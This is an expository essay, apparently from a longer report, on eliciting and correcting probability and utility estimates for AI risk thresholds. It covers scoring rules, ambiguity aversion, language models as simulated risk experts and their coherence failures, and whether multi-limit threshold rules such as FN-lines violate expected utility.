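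A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre. It reanalyses the original data, so it checks the calculations but not whether other people would behave the same way. None of the stated chances was below 20%, so the experiment doesn't show how large the pull would be at 1%. The pull may not grow steadily as the chance approaches zero, because when the evidence settled which urn it was, 84.5% of answers were exactly 0% or 100%.

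The distortion also affects beliefs that people form themselves. Danz and colleagues asked 142 students how likely they were to have come first in a group of four on an arithmetic task. Among students who didn't see the numbers, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance. Among those who did, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. If the same happened on a risk panel, experts who disagreed would appear to agree.

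### Correcting the reports afterwards

*A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extends scoring rules to people who violate expected utility by measuring how the rule distorts their reports. The analyst first applies the rule to events with known chances, such as drawing a marked ball from a box of 100, and records the probability the respondent states for each. If she states 9% when the chance is 1%, and later states 9% for a cyberattack, the analyst records her belief as 1%.

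The correction requires no theory about why she states 9%. Risk aversion, probability weighting and the temptation to insure herself all affect her reports on the known chances, so the correction covers all three if they affect her other reports equally. But each respondent needs her own correction curve, and a risk panel would need most of its known chances below 5%. The correction also magnifies small inconsistencies in the reports. With the weighting function used above, reports of 2.3% and 3.5% correspond to beliefs of 0.1% and 0.2%.

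The correction can't recover beliefs that lead to the same report, such as those between 36% and 64%. The analyst can avoid this by adding a fixed bonus, at least as large as the top payment, that the respondent receives only if the event happens. The respondent then always earns more when the event happens, so her best report is w(p), which is different for every belief.

### Ambiguity aversion

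Matching probabilities and the Offerman correction both compare an unknown chance with a known one, and many people treat the two differently. In the best-known example, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or black. This dislike of unknown chances is called ambiguity aversion.

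Such a person might find a bet on red from the unknown urn as good as a known 45% chance, and give the same answer for black. One colour must come up, so the two answers can't both be her beliefs. If wᵤ is her weighting function for unknown chances, her matching probability q solves

w(q) = wᵤ(p),

and the weights cancel only if the two functions are the same.

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion*, tested whether ambiguity affects utilities as well as decision weights. They measured the utilities of 75 economics students using two urns of ten balls each, one with known contents and one with unknown contents. They could not reject the hypothesis that utility and loss aversion were the same for both urns, which supports the view that ambiguity aversion comes from the decision weights. If so, the trade-off method for measuring utilities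 still works when chances are unknown, but matching probabilities don't. The choices were all hypothetical because they involved large losses.

A dislike of unknown chances can make the elicited probability too low or too high, depending on the method. Suppose Farah believes a major attack is 4% likely, but values a bet on the attack the same as a known 2% chance of winning, and a bet on no attack the same as a known 92% chance. Her matching probability for the attack is 2%. Under the quadratic rule, she earns more if there is no attack, so her dislike of unknown chances lowers the weight she gives to "no attack". The Offerman correction would then give 1 − 0.92 = 8%. If the limit is 5%, the model passes with the matching probability and fails with the Offerman correction, although Farah's belief is the same.

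An analyst who uses matching probabilities should therefore ask about both the event and its complement. Farah's answers add up to 94% when they should add up to 100%. If her ordinary stated probabilities do add up to 100%, ambiguity aversion is the likely cause, since incoherent beliefs would probably affect those probabilities too. Averaging 2% and 8% gives 5%, which is closer to her belief but still not equal to it. Other people may prefer unknown chances when an event is unlikely, and their errors would be in the opposite direction.

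### Splitting an event into equally likely parts

The analyst can avoid known chances altogether by having the respondent compare bets on unknown events. He asks Farah for an amount of damage such that she would be equally happy to win $100 if the year's worst cyberattack costs less than that, or if it costs more. Both bets have the same prize, and she has about the same kind of information on each. If she weights both in the same way, equal preference means equal probability:

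wᵤ(P(less)) = wᵤ(P(more)), so P(less) = P(more) = 1/2.

He then asks her to split the upper half in the same way, then the upper quarter, and so on. In an invented example, her answers are $20 million, $50 million, $100 million, $200 million, $400 million, $700 million and $1.2 billion. The probability of damage above $700 million is then 1/2⁶, or 1.6%, and above $1.2 billion it is 1/2⁷, or 0.8%. Her probability of an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage is therefore between 0.8% and 1.6%, although she never had to state a small probability.

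Each split depends on the previous one, so early mistakes carry over. The analyst can check the first few splits by testing whether Farah is equally happy to bet on the middle half of the damage range and on the two outer quarters together. A more serious problem is that the outer part of each split may feel more uncertain to her than the inner part. Experts know a fair amount about attacks costing $20 million but very little about attacks costing billions. If Farah dislikes betting on what she knows least about, she will set each dividing point too low, and the analyst will underestimate the risk of extreme damage.

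### Events that nobody can pay out on

All these methods require someone to observe whether the event happens and then pay a forecaster who can use the money. Neither would be possible after human extinction. A prize that Farah would win only if humanity died out is worth nothing to her, so her matching probability is 0% whatever she believes. Under the quadratic rule, she cares only about the payment she receives if humanity survives, 1 − q², which she maximises by stating 0%.

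Milder catastrophes cause a smaller version of the same error. Let k be the value of a dollar to her after the catastrophe, relative to its value otherwise. If she maximises expected payment adjusted for this value, her best report satisfies

q/(1 − q) = k × p/(1 − p).

With k = 0.1, someone whose belief is 10% reports 1.1%. Her matching probability would also be 1.1%, so comparing the two methods wouldn't reveal the problem.

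The analyst could instead pay her now and have her repay the money later if humanity survives. But the interest rate then matters far more than a small risk of extinction. At 4% interest, $100 now is worth about $148 in ten years. Raising the rate to 4.1% increases the fair repayment by about as much as a 1% chance of extinction would, so the repayment she accepts would mostly reflect how she feels about borrowing.

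Another possibility is to pay only for the parts of a forecast that will resolve. If a forecast breaks the path to a biological attack into steps, the first might be a model passing a certain laboratory-planning test this year. Payment can encourage careful answers about that step, but not about the later steps, where most of the disagreement probably lies.

### Unpaid answers and predictions about other forecasters

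Asking people for a probability without paying them for accuracy avoids the distortions that payment creates. They don't have to choose a gamble, so probability weighting and ambiguity aversion don't directly affect their answers. But according to lecture slides by Healy and Kagel, the answers are noisier and more often defaults such as 50%.

Online experiments suggest that payment doesn't always improve accuracy. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) compared a flat fee with the binarised rule and a random-draw mechanism of Karni's kind. The flat fee took the least time, and the random-draw mechanism was the hardest to understand. When the experimenters had supplied the probabilities, average accuracy was the same for all three. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, a more recent comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, found that the two paid methods required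 significantly more mental effort than unpaid answers. The participants had no reason to lie about a probability that the experimenters already knew, so these experiments don't show whether payment would increase honesty in someone who may have a reason to lie, such as a safety researcher whose employer wants to release a model.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, which works even for extinction because the answers are available within days. In a typical design, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and scores each person against the other group's median, m. With the quadratic formula, her payment is

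1 − (q − m)²,

and she does best to state the average value she expects m to have. If she thinks the other group is careful, honest and as well informed as she is, that should be close to her own best estimate.

The method fails when a forecaster thinks the others are wrong. If she believes the risk is 0.5% but expects them to say 5%, she earns the most by saying 5%. A whole panel could settle on 5% because everyone expects everyone else to say it, so high scores show only that forecasters can predict one another. She also has no incentive to use knowledge that the other group lacks, even though that knowledge may be why she is on the panel.

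Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed a score that doesn't favour the majority. Each expert gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give it, and answers that are more common than the group predicted score highly. Suppose 30% of experts say that the risk exceeds 1%, but the group predicted 20%. On a logarithmic scale, that answer scores ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ −0.13. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so under Prelec's assumptions, honesty maximises the expected score even for an expert who knows she is in the minority.

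Those assumptions include maximising the expected score. Sandroni and Shmaya show how to pay both Prelec's score and the quadratic score as chances of a prize, so that attitudes to risk no longer matter. But experts would have to work out their overall chance of winning, as under the binarised rule. Even if every expert is honest, neither Prelec's score nor reciprocal scoring can detect an error they all share.

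### Which method suits which estimate

For events that will resolve soon and aren't rare, such as whether a model will pass a specified hacking test by March, a Karni list or clock is a good choice. Organisers who prefer the binarised rule should describe how it works, say truthfully that accuracy gives the best chance of winning, and provide the numbers only on request. Organisers can also test accuracy directly by asking dozens of questions about such events and comparing the answers with what happens.

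Bets on whether a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion will occur within a year can be paid out, even though such attacks are rare. The analyst should mainly ask for the probability directly, without payment. A matching-probability list with most of its rows below 5% can serve as a check, as long as it covers both the event and its complement. Splitting the range of damage provides a second check that doesn't depend on known chances. If the three methods give 1%, 1.5% and 2%, the analyst can report that range. If the estimates are as far apart as 1% and 9%, the analyst should find out why before comparing either with a limit. Waiting for the outcome won't settle which estimate is right, because a year without such an attack has a probability of 99% under the first and 91% under the second.

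The Offerman correction is worth the effort when the same experts will answer many scored questions over several years, because each expert's correction curve can be reused. In a single interview, repeating questions and testing coherence is a better use of the time.

For extinction, or any disaster after which money would mean little, the regulator should rely on unpaid answers from experts with no stake in the decision. She can also ask these experts to predict one another's answers, but should keep those predictions separate from the risk estimate. If most of the panel says 1% but expects the others to say 10%, reciprocal scoring alone, which rewards experts for predicting one another's answers, would have given her 10% instead of the panel's own estimate of 1%.

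## Language models as estimators of risk

Experts who can answer these questions are scarce and slow to consult. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help estimate the risk from one kind of ransomware attack. Nine agreed, and each had to supply about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. The project covered nine kinds of attack, so for the other eight the researchers used simulated experts, language models prompted to answer as particular specialists.

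Simulated experts supply p, the estimated risk that a regulator compares with the limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists them as a possible replacement for, or supplement to, human experts, because few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk. It recommends using the same structured process with them as with people, such as a Delphi study. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also proposes simulated panels, but cites a 2024 study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

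### Simulated experts in a cyber risk model

Each of the nine risk models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. The estimators state what each factor would be if attackers had full access to an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want the results to support claims about how much annual damage to expect from an AI model with a given benchmark score. A regulator could compare that figure directly with a limit.

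The simulated panel consisted of one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five profiles. One profile, the "Red Team Operator", describes someone who has led simulated attacks on large companies and focuses on what works in practice. The prompt has the model analyse the benchmark task, set a plausible range, look for over- or underconfidence, and consider whether the implications are realistic before it gives a final estimate.

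On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies the factors. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half the human experts', their expected harm is an eighth of the human figure. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's.

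This doesn't show that the simulated experts were wrong. They wrote that success at self-contained hacking puzzles is weak evidence of an ability to attack real companies, which is a reasonable doubt. Human experts also disagree. In an earlier test, the simulated estimates closely followed those of one human group but not a second.

However, the simulated answers contained a contradiction. The prompt stated that the AI system could solve the described task and every easier one, so the estimated risk should never fall as the tasks get harder, but for some factors it did. The human panel's total risk rose steadily with difficulty, although one expert gave the same estimate for every task and another gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues point out that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to keep their answers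 in order.

In two of the nine models, expected losses with current AI even fell below the baseline. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from the ranges they gave. For quantities, the researchers calculate the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $2 million, but could be anywhere from $1 million to $30 million. The mean is $6.5 million. If an estimator keeps the same most likely value but lowers the top of the range to $4 million, the mean drops to about $2.2 million, and the risk appears to fall by two-thirds. An analyst should therefore test the ranges as well as the most likely values. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

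### Whether the probabilities fit together

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tested the estimator for consistency by describing the same AI systems by their scores on two different benchmarks. They found that the two estimates of how much a system would help attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, and concluded that the estimator is internally consistent. But an estimator that gave every system roughly the same number would also pass this test, and 3.6 points is a large gap if the limit is 5%.

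Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, ran a much larger complement test. They gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure, such as passing and not passing an exam. Their score is

score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

The averages ranged from +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a scenario stated the probability, every model's score was zero, so the errors arise when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

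The score shows whether a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more or less than 100%, but it can't show whether the model understates risk. A model that gives 80% for success and 40% for failure scores +20, and so does one that gives 40% for success and 80% for failure. The formula therefore doesn't justify Cho and Koshiyama's interpretation of a positive score as optimism.

Two other tests covered five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. On 50 items, the models committed the conjunction fallacy, rating a narrower event as more likely than the broader one, in 0–10% of cases. On another 96 items, the models received increasingly strong evidence, which should have moved their probabilities steadily in one direction. The probabilities moved the wrong way in 27–47% of cases. The conjunction fallacy is a textbook error, so the models may have learned to avoid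 it without learning to handle evidence consistently, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Noise could account for some of the reversals. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the evidence should raise the probability by 3 points, a single answer given with the evidence will be lower than one given without it about 30% of the time. Reversals are still a serious problem for risk modelling. Murray and colleagues use simulated experts to judge how risk grows with an AI system's ability, and those experts made the same kind of error.

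### A model built to output probabilities

Some developers now sell models that return a probability instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested one of these, TypeSafe's Jev, on 160 items. In 100 of them, the model had to judge whether one passage implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, it had to judge whether a passage of medical research supported a positive, negative or inconclusive answer. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item, so the researchers could ask for the probability of each label, of its negation and of the other two labels together, and check whether the answers were consistent.

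For comparison, Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, answered the same questions, and its probabilities were obtained in two ways. A language model writes text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The first method compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer. In the second, the model writes its probabilities as numbers. Each system answered 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about a label and the other about its negation.

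| System | Average total for a label and its negation | Average distance from 100% | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 105.4% | 6.4 points | 6.7% |
| Qwen, first token | 73.6% | 29.3 points | 41.7% |
| Qwen, stated | 105.4% | 12.2 points | 11.9% |

Jev came closest to coherence, but its violations were about five times as large as the variation in its answers when the same question was repeated. When Li and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each of the three labels, Jev's probabilities for the labels added up to 114% on average. When they instead asked which of the three labels applied, its probability for a given label differed by about 9 percentage points from the one it gave in the yes-or-no format.

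As in the 2026 Delphi study, the format kept each of Qwen's stated answers coherent, because the researchers scaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 100%. They found the contradictions only when they compared answers to separate questions.

None of these items concerned a rare event or a forecast, so the errors may differ in size for catastrophe risk. Jev reports whole percentages, and a study that Li and colleagues cite found no zeros in 2.4 million answers. So the lowest probability Jev can give in practice is 1%, which is far above strict limits such as the one in a million used for nuclear plants.

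Other researchers measure a model's incoherence by the sure loss a trader could inflict on it by betting against its forecasts. This puts different kinds of contradiction on one scale. An audit called Jevify applied such a measure to 4,749 groups of related questions. Li and colleagues report a loss of 0.081 for Jev, compared with 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models without special tuning.

Like squared error, though, this measure gives little weight to contradictions about rare events. A model that gives 1% for any major attack and 3% for a major attack on a bank has the same sure loss as one that gives 50% and 52%.

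### Choices between gambles

A regulator might also want language models to stand in for the panel that values the outcomes. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the four expected-utility axioms, including independence. Models that generated reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. The overall score pools all four axioms, so a model can score high while often violating independence.

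With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B chose almost entirely by expected value. It weighted probabilities almost in proportion to their size, and its utility for money was nearly linear. A model like this should pass the common ratio and Allais tests easily, but like the expected-harm formula, it would give no extra weight to very large losses. It also strongly preferred known chances to unknown ones, so an analyst couldn't rely on its matching probabilities.

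Asking a model to imitate the public may not help either. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models predict that people will choose between gambles far more rationally than they do. A simulated citizens' panel would probably show fewer violations of the independence axiom than a real one, and a regulator could wrongly conclude that the public's limits don't depend on which question is asked.

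Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning. They ranked the investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. However, moving an option to a different position could change how strongly a model preferred it, and so could adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the others. The effect of the added option violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition differs from the independence axiom of expected utility, which concerns mixing each of two lotteries with a third.

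These shifts changed the models' choices only when two options were nearly equal in value. But a risk limit is the point at which deploying and holding back are equally good, so an analyst searching for a model's limit is working where the order of the options matters most.

All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so the choice of model would affect the limit. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned a model (trained it further on selected examples) until its choices matched a preset tolerance for risk. A developer could use the same technique to produce a simulated panel that sets a lenient limit.

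The wording of a profile can have a similar effect. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small models a standard questionnaire on financial risk. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 15.9 with a cautious one and 44.6 with an aggressive one. They also fitted many kinds of utility function to the models' choices between lotteries. The best function predicted 94% of choices for one model but only 60% for another, compared with about half for guessing. An analyst should check this fit before using any utility taken from the fitted function.

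### Sensitivity to expected utility

A model may follow expected utility most of the time without following it perfectly. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a way to measure how closely its choices do so. "Subjective" means that the probabilities are the chooser's own. If η₁ to ηₙ are the expected utilities of the options, the probability of choosing option i is

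P(i) = e^(αηᵢ) / (e^(αη₁) + … + e^(αηₙ)).

The sensitivity is α. At α = 0 the model chooses at random, and as α grows it picks the best option more reliably. If one of two options is better by 0.1 on the utility scale, the model chooses it 73% of the time when α = 10 and 95% of the time when α = 30.

With two options, this is the logistic model of noisy choice, so a model with a constant α can show an apparent common ratio effect without violating independence. α also depends on the utility scale and the set of questions. Helzner therefore supports comparisons only within a single experimental design and doesn't use α to rank models by overall rationality.

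Choices reveal α much more precisely than they reveal the beliefs and utilities behind it. A model may refuse to deploy because it assigns catastrophe a high probability or a very low utility, and its choices barely distinguish the two explanations. Adding gambles with known probabilities should separate them in principle, but in Helzner's simulations it narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%. A regulator needs separate values for p and u(S), so a high α is not enough to set or apply a threshold.

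Helzner tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns like Ellsberg's. He varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found a clear pattern in α in two of the four combinations of model and task. He presents this as a demonstration of the method, and it doesn't establish much about the models.

### Adapting the human tests

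Repeated and paired questions are easier to use with language models than with people. An analyst can start a new session for each question, so the model can't repeat a remembered answer or answer the second question in a pair by subtracting its first answer from 100. Asking many questions is also cheap. Li and colleagues' 3,360 requests to Jev cost less than eight cents in total.

But a thousand answers from one model are not equivalent to the answers of a thousand experts. If each answer has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of c, the average of n answers has an error variance of

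σ²[c + (1 − c)/n].

If the errors of simulated experts have a pairwise correlation of c = 0.8, averaging five experts' estimates reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 8%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by 11%. Averaging nine independent experts' estimates would reduce it by two-thirds. In Murray and colleagues' study, the simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' estimates, which could mean that the simulated experts agreed for good reasons or that the five profiles made little difference.

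The variation between repeated answers can also be misleadingly small. At a low temperature, a model may give almost the same answer every time, so even a trivial shift between two questions will look like a coherence violation. The analyst should measure how much paraphrasing the question or reordering the options changes the answers, and use that as the noise level. In one audit that Li and colleagues cite, Jev's errors on negated questions were no larger than the changes a paraphrase produced. Some rewordings have little effect. When Cho and Koshiyama changed "a person" to "you" or "your friend", the scores of two models moved by less than two points.

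The probabilities that language models state tend to cluster on round numbers, as people's do, but how common a number is in text can affect even a model's factual answers. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, probably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may count better, but a model may still answer "5%" partly because people often write "5%". Asking for odds such as "1 in 400" gives a second estimate on a finer scale.

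Famous test items are a bigger problem. Allais's gambles appear in countless textbooks and articles, along with the usual human answers and the explanation of why they violate expected utility. A model could reproduce either, so neither a pass nor a failure on the original numbers says much. The analyst should build new items with the same structure:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
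| First | Status quo for certain | 35% good deployment, 63% status quo, 2% catastrophe |
| Second | 37% status quo, 63% catastrophe | 35% good deployment, 65% catastrophe |

The independence axiom requires the model to choose the safer option in both rows or the riskier option in both, unless it ranks the two equally. If it passes on Allais's original numbers but fails on items like this, memorisation is a likely explanation. The analyst should keep the new items private, since developers may train later models on anything published.

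The analyst also has to decide in advance which probability counts as the model's answer. In Li and colleagues' test, the first-token probabilities for a label and its negation added up to far less than 1, while the stated probabilities added up to slightly more than 1. First-token probabilities also come before any written reasoning, so they may differ from the answer the model would give after working through the problem. Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, which leaves only stated numbers and how often the model makes each choice when asked repeatedly. The analyst needs to record the exact version of the model and run the tests again when the developer updates it.

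### Consistent and wrong

A coherent model can be badly wrong, just as a coherent expert can, but a failed test does provide some information about accuracy. Let s be the stated probability of an event, n the stated probability that it won't happen, and p the correct probability. Whatever p is, the errors satisfy

|s − p| + |n − (1 − p)| ≥ |s + n − 1|.

Jev's pairs of answers missed a total of 100% by 6.4 points on average, so its average error must have been at least 3.2 points per answer. For a coherent model this minimum is zero, but coherence doesn't limit how large the errors can be.

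Training could weaken the connection further. Researchers have proposed training methods that reward logically consistent answers, and a model trained this way could pass every test in this section without gaining any information about cyberattacks. Agreement with human experts doesn't prove that a model's estimates are accurate either, because both may rely on the same mistaken reports. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to register predictions for experiments that compare how well people carry out cyber tasks with and without AI. If the simulated experts predicted those results accurately, a regulator would have some reason to trust them on the steps tested, though not yet on the number of attackers or the amount of damage.

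## Whether the threshold rule itself is coherent

A regulator can collect coherent probabilities and utilities and still make inconsistent decisions, because the rule that turns those numbers into a decision can itself violate the independence axiom. This easily happens when the rule contains more than one limit.

### Two limits and a coin toss

Suppose a threshold rule limits the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 or more people to 1 in 1,000, and the yearly chance of one that kills 1,000 or more to 1 in 100,000. AI systems A and B have the same benefits. The only accident A could cause would kill 10 people, and the only accident B could cause would kill 1,000. A developer proposes to choose which system to deploy by tossing a coin.

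| | Chance of 10 or more deaths | Chance of 1,000 or more deaths | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 100 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | |
| System A | 150 in 100,000 | 0 | Rejected |
| System B | 1.5 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100,000 | Rejected |
| Coin toss | 75.75 in 100,000 | 0.75 in 100,000 | Accepted |

The regulator rejects both systems but accepts a gamble that is certain to end in one of them. To see that this violates independence, let S be the status quo, in which the developer deploys neither. If rejecting a system means preferring S to it, she prefers S to A and S to B. Mix both sides of the preference for S over A with B, in equal parts:

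½S + ½B is better than ½A + ½B.

Then mix both sides of the preference for S over B with S:

S is better than ½S + ½B.

By transitivity, S is better than ½A + ½B, which is the coin toss. She should therefore reject the toss as well.

Not knowing what a system can do has the same effect as choosing a system by tossing a coin, which no developer would do. Suppose the developer has one model and thinks it equally likely to have A's flaw or B's. The untested model passes both limits. A free test would reveal which flaw it has, but the model would then fail whatever the result, so the developer has a good reason not to run the test.

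### When free information looks harmful

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proves that anyone who violates the independence axiom will turn down free information in some choice. Suppose a person prefers lottery Y to lottery X, but prefers a mixture of X and a third lottery R to the same mixture of Y and R. Before she chooses between the mixtures, someone offers to tell her whether she will get R. If she accepts and learns that she won't, she will choose Y, so accepting amounts to choosing the mixture with Y. She prefers the mixture with X, so she declines.

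She might object that she could accept the information and stick to X anyway. Wakker replies that she has no way to bind herself, and that the argument only requires her to foresee what she will choose. He also assumes that the information changes only her probabilities, so it can't frighten her or make her responsible for the outcome. He admits that these assumptions may make the argument look circular, and that it may be better read as a proposal for how to set up decision theory.

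A rule with only one limit can cause the same problem if the regulator approves whichever plan has the greatest benefits within the limit. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gives an example in which free information has a negative value under a probability limit, and perfect information is worse than partial information.

An invented case shows how this can happen. A model has a 0.8% chance of causing a disaster, the limit is 1%, and deployment brings $10 billion of benefits before any disaster occurs. A free test would detect half of the potential disasters and never give a false alarm. There is a 0.4% chance that it predicts a disaster, in which case the regulator has to block the model. Expected benefits fall to $9.96 billion, so the test seems to cost $40 million. With a perfect test, the chance of a block would be 0.8% and the test would seem to cost $80 million,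 although it would prevent every disaster.

The tests look harmful because the regulator places no value on reducing a risk that is already below the limit. She could avoid the apparent loss by applying the limit once, before the test, but she would then have to allow a model that the test has just shown will cause a disaster. It is better to count the harm alongside the benefits. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the partial test prevents $4 billion of expected harm for $40 million of lost benefits. Researchers debated for years whether probability limits could be translated into utilities in this way. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, illustrates how hard it still is to explain the value of information under such limits.

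### Limits that fall as deaths rise

Safety regulators often set a limit for every size of accident. Let F(n) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. The regulator requires F(n) to stay at or below a limit line

C(n) = L/n^α,

where L is the limit for a single death and α is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. Analysts call this an FN-criterion line. The Dutch rule for nuclear plants has a slope of 2. It allows a chance of 1 in 100,000 per year for at least 10 deaths, and divides this by N² for 10 × N deaths. The limit is therefore 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. A draft amendment to the nuclear decree, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Besluit tot wijziging van het Besluit kerninstallaties, splijtstoffen en ertsen*, leaves this limit unchanged.

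A line of this kind works like many separate caps, so the coin toss is a counterexample to it too. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Their test for consistency is that two systems that are each just tolerable should remain just tolerable when assessed together against the sum of their limits.

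Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with the line C(n) = 1/n. One system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Each system is exactly at the limit. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more people, which is only 55% of the combined limit of 2/10, or 0.2. For accidents that kill 100 or more, they are at 50% of the combined limit. Halving the combined frequencies and limits gives the coin toss again, because a toss between the systems has the average of their frequencies and is held to the original line.

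The charge of unreasonableness arises because only the point closest to the line, or furthest above it, affects the decision. In Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, the limit for one death is 0.01 per year and the slope is 1. A system with only one possible size of accident can then cause at most 0.01 expected deaths a year. Another system might touch the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000. Its expected deaths are the sum of F(n) over all n:

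0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075.

The line makes the two equally acceptable, although one is expected to kill 7.5 times as many people.

Regulators may choose a steeper line because they consider one accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Høj shows that a slope of α makes the badness of an accident proportional to n^α, where n is the number of deaths. If one death counts as 7 million Swiss francs, an accident with 1,000 deaths counts as 7 trillion francs at a slope of 2, and 7,000 trillion at a slope of 3. The world's annual output is less than 100 trillion. Instead of a steeper line, Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents. That is good advice for a chemical plant, but the indirect consequences of an AI catastrophe might include a society that never recovers, and a slope of 2 could then be too low.

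### Replies from regulators and risk analysts

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defends its limits as practical tools. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE acknowledges that FN-curves have drawbacks, but says it found them helpful "in the absence of much else". It based the limit on the risk from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after Parliament discussed it. HSE says the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam, and describes its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

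Below the limit, HSE still expects companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. This requirement largely answers Blau's problem, because a free test that prevents disasters is plainly a reasonable precaution. It helps less with the coin toss. HSE could refuse the toss on other grounds, but it would then need another rule, which would also have to be coherent.

HSE also objects to relying on utility alone, because comparing costs with benefits sets no upper bound on risk, and HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable. It therefore starts from the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, and limits the risk of death for a member of the public to 1 in 10,000 per year. Such a limit can make it reasonable to choose between plans by tossing a coin. Suppose one plan exposes only a northern town to a risk of 1.5 in 10,000, and another exposes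 only a southern town to the same risk. Each plan breaks the limit, but a coin toss between them gives everyone in both towns a risk of 0.75 in 10,000, which is within the limit, and shares the danger more fairly.

I think this is a good reason to doubt independence when a lottery decides who bears a risk, unless the description of each outcome includes how fairly the regulator chose the victims. But it doesn't justify the toss between A and B if the same people are exposed to both systems, because the toss then doesn't divide the risk between different people. Expected utility also allows an upper bound, because a regulator can cap the expected harm.

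Replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility, a more permissive theory, reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Abrahamsen and Aven (2008), in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*, show that such limits can also violate rank-dependent utility's weaker independence axiom, which applies only to options that rank the possible events in the same order.

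Because AI risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without being the sole basis for a strict rule. Following this advice also limits the damage an incoherent rule can do, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check how a company reached its decision.

### Comparing the rules

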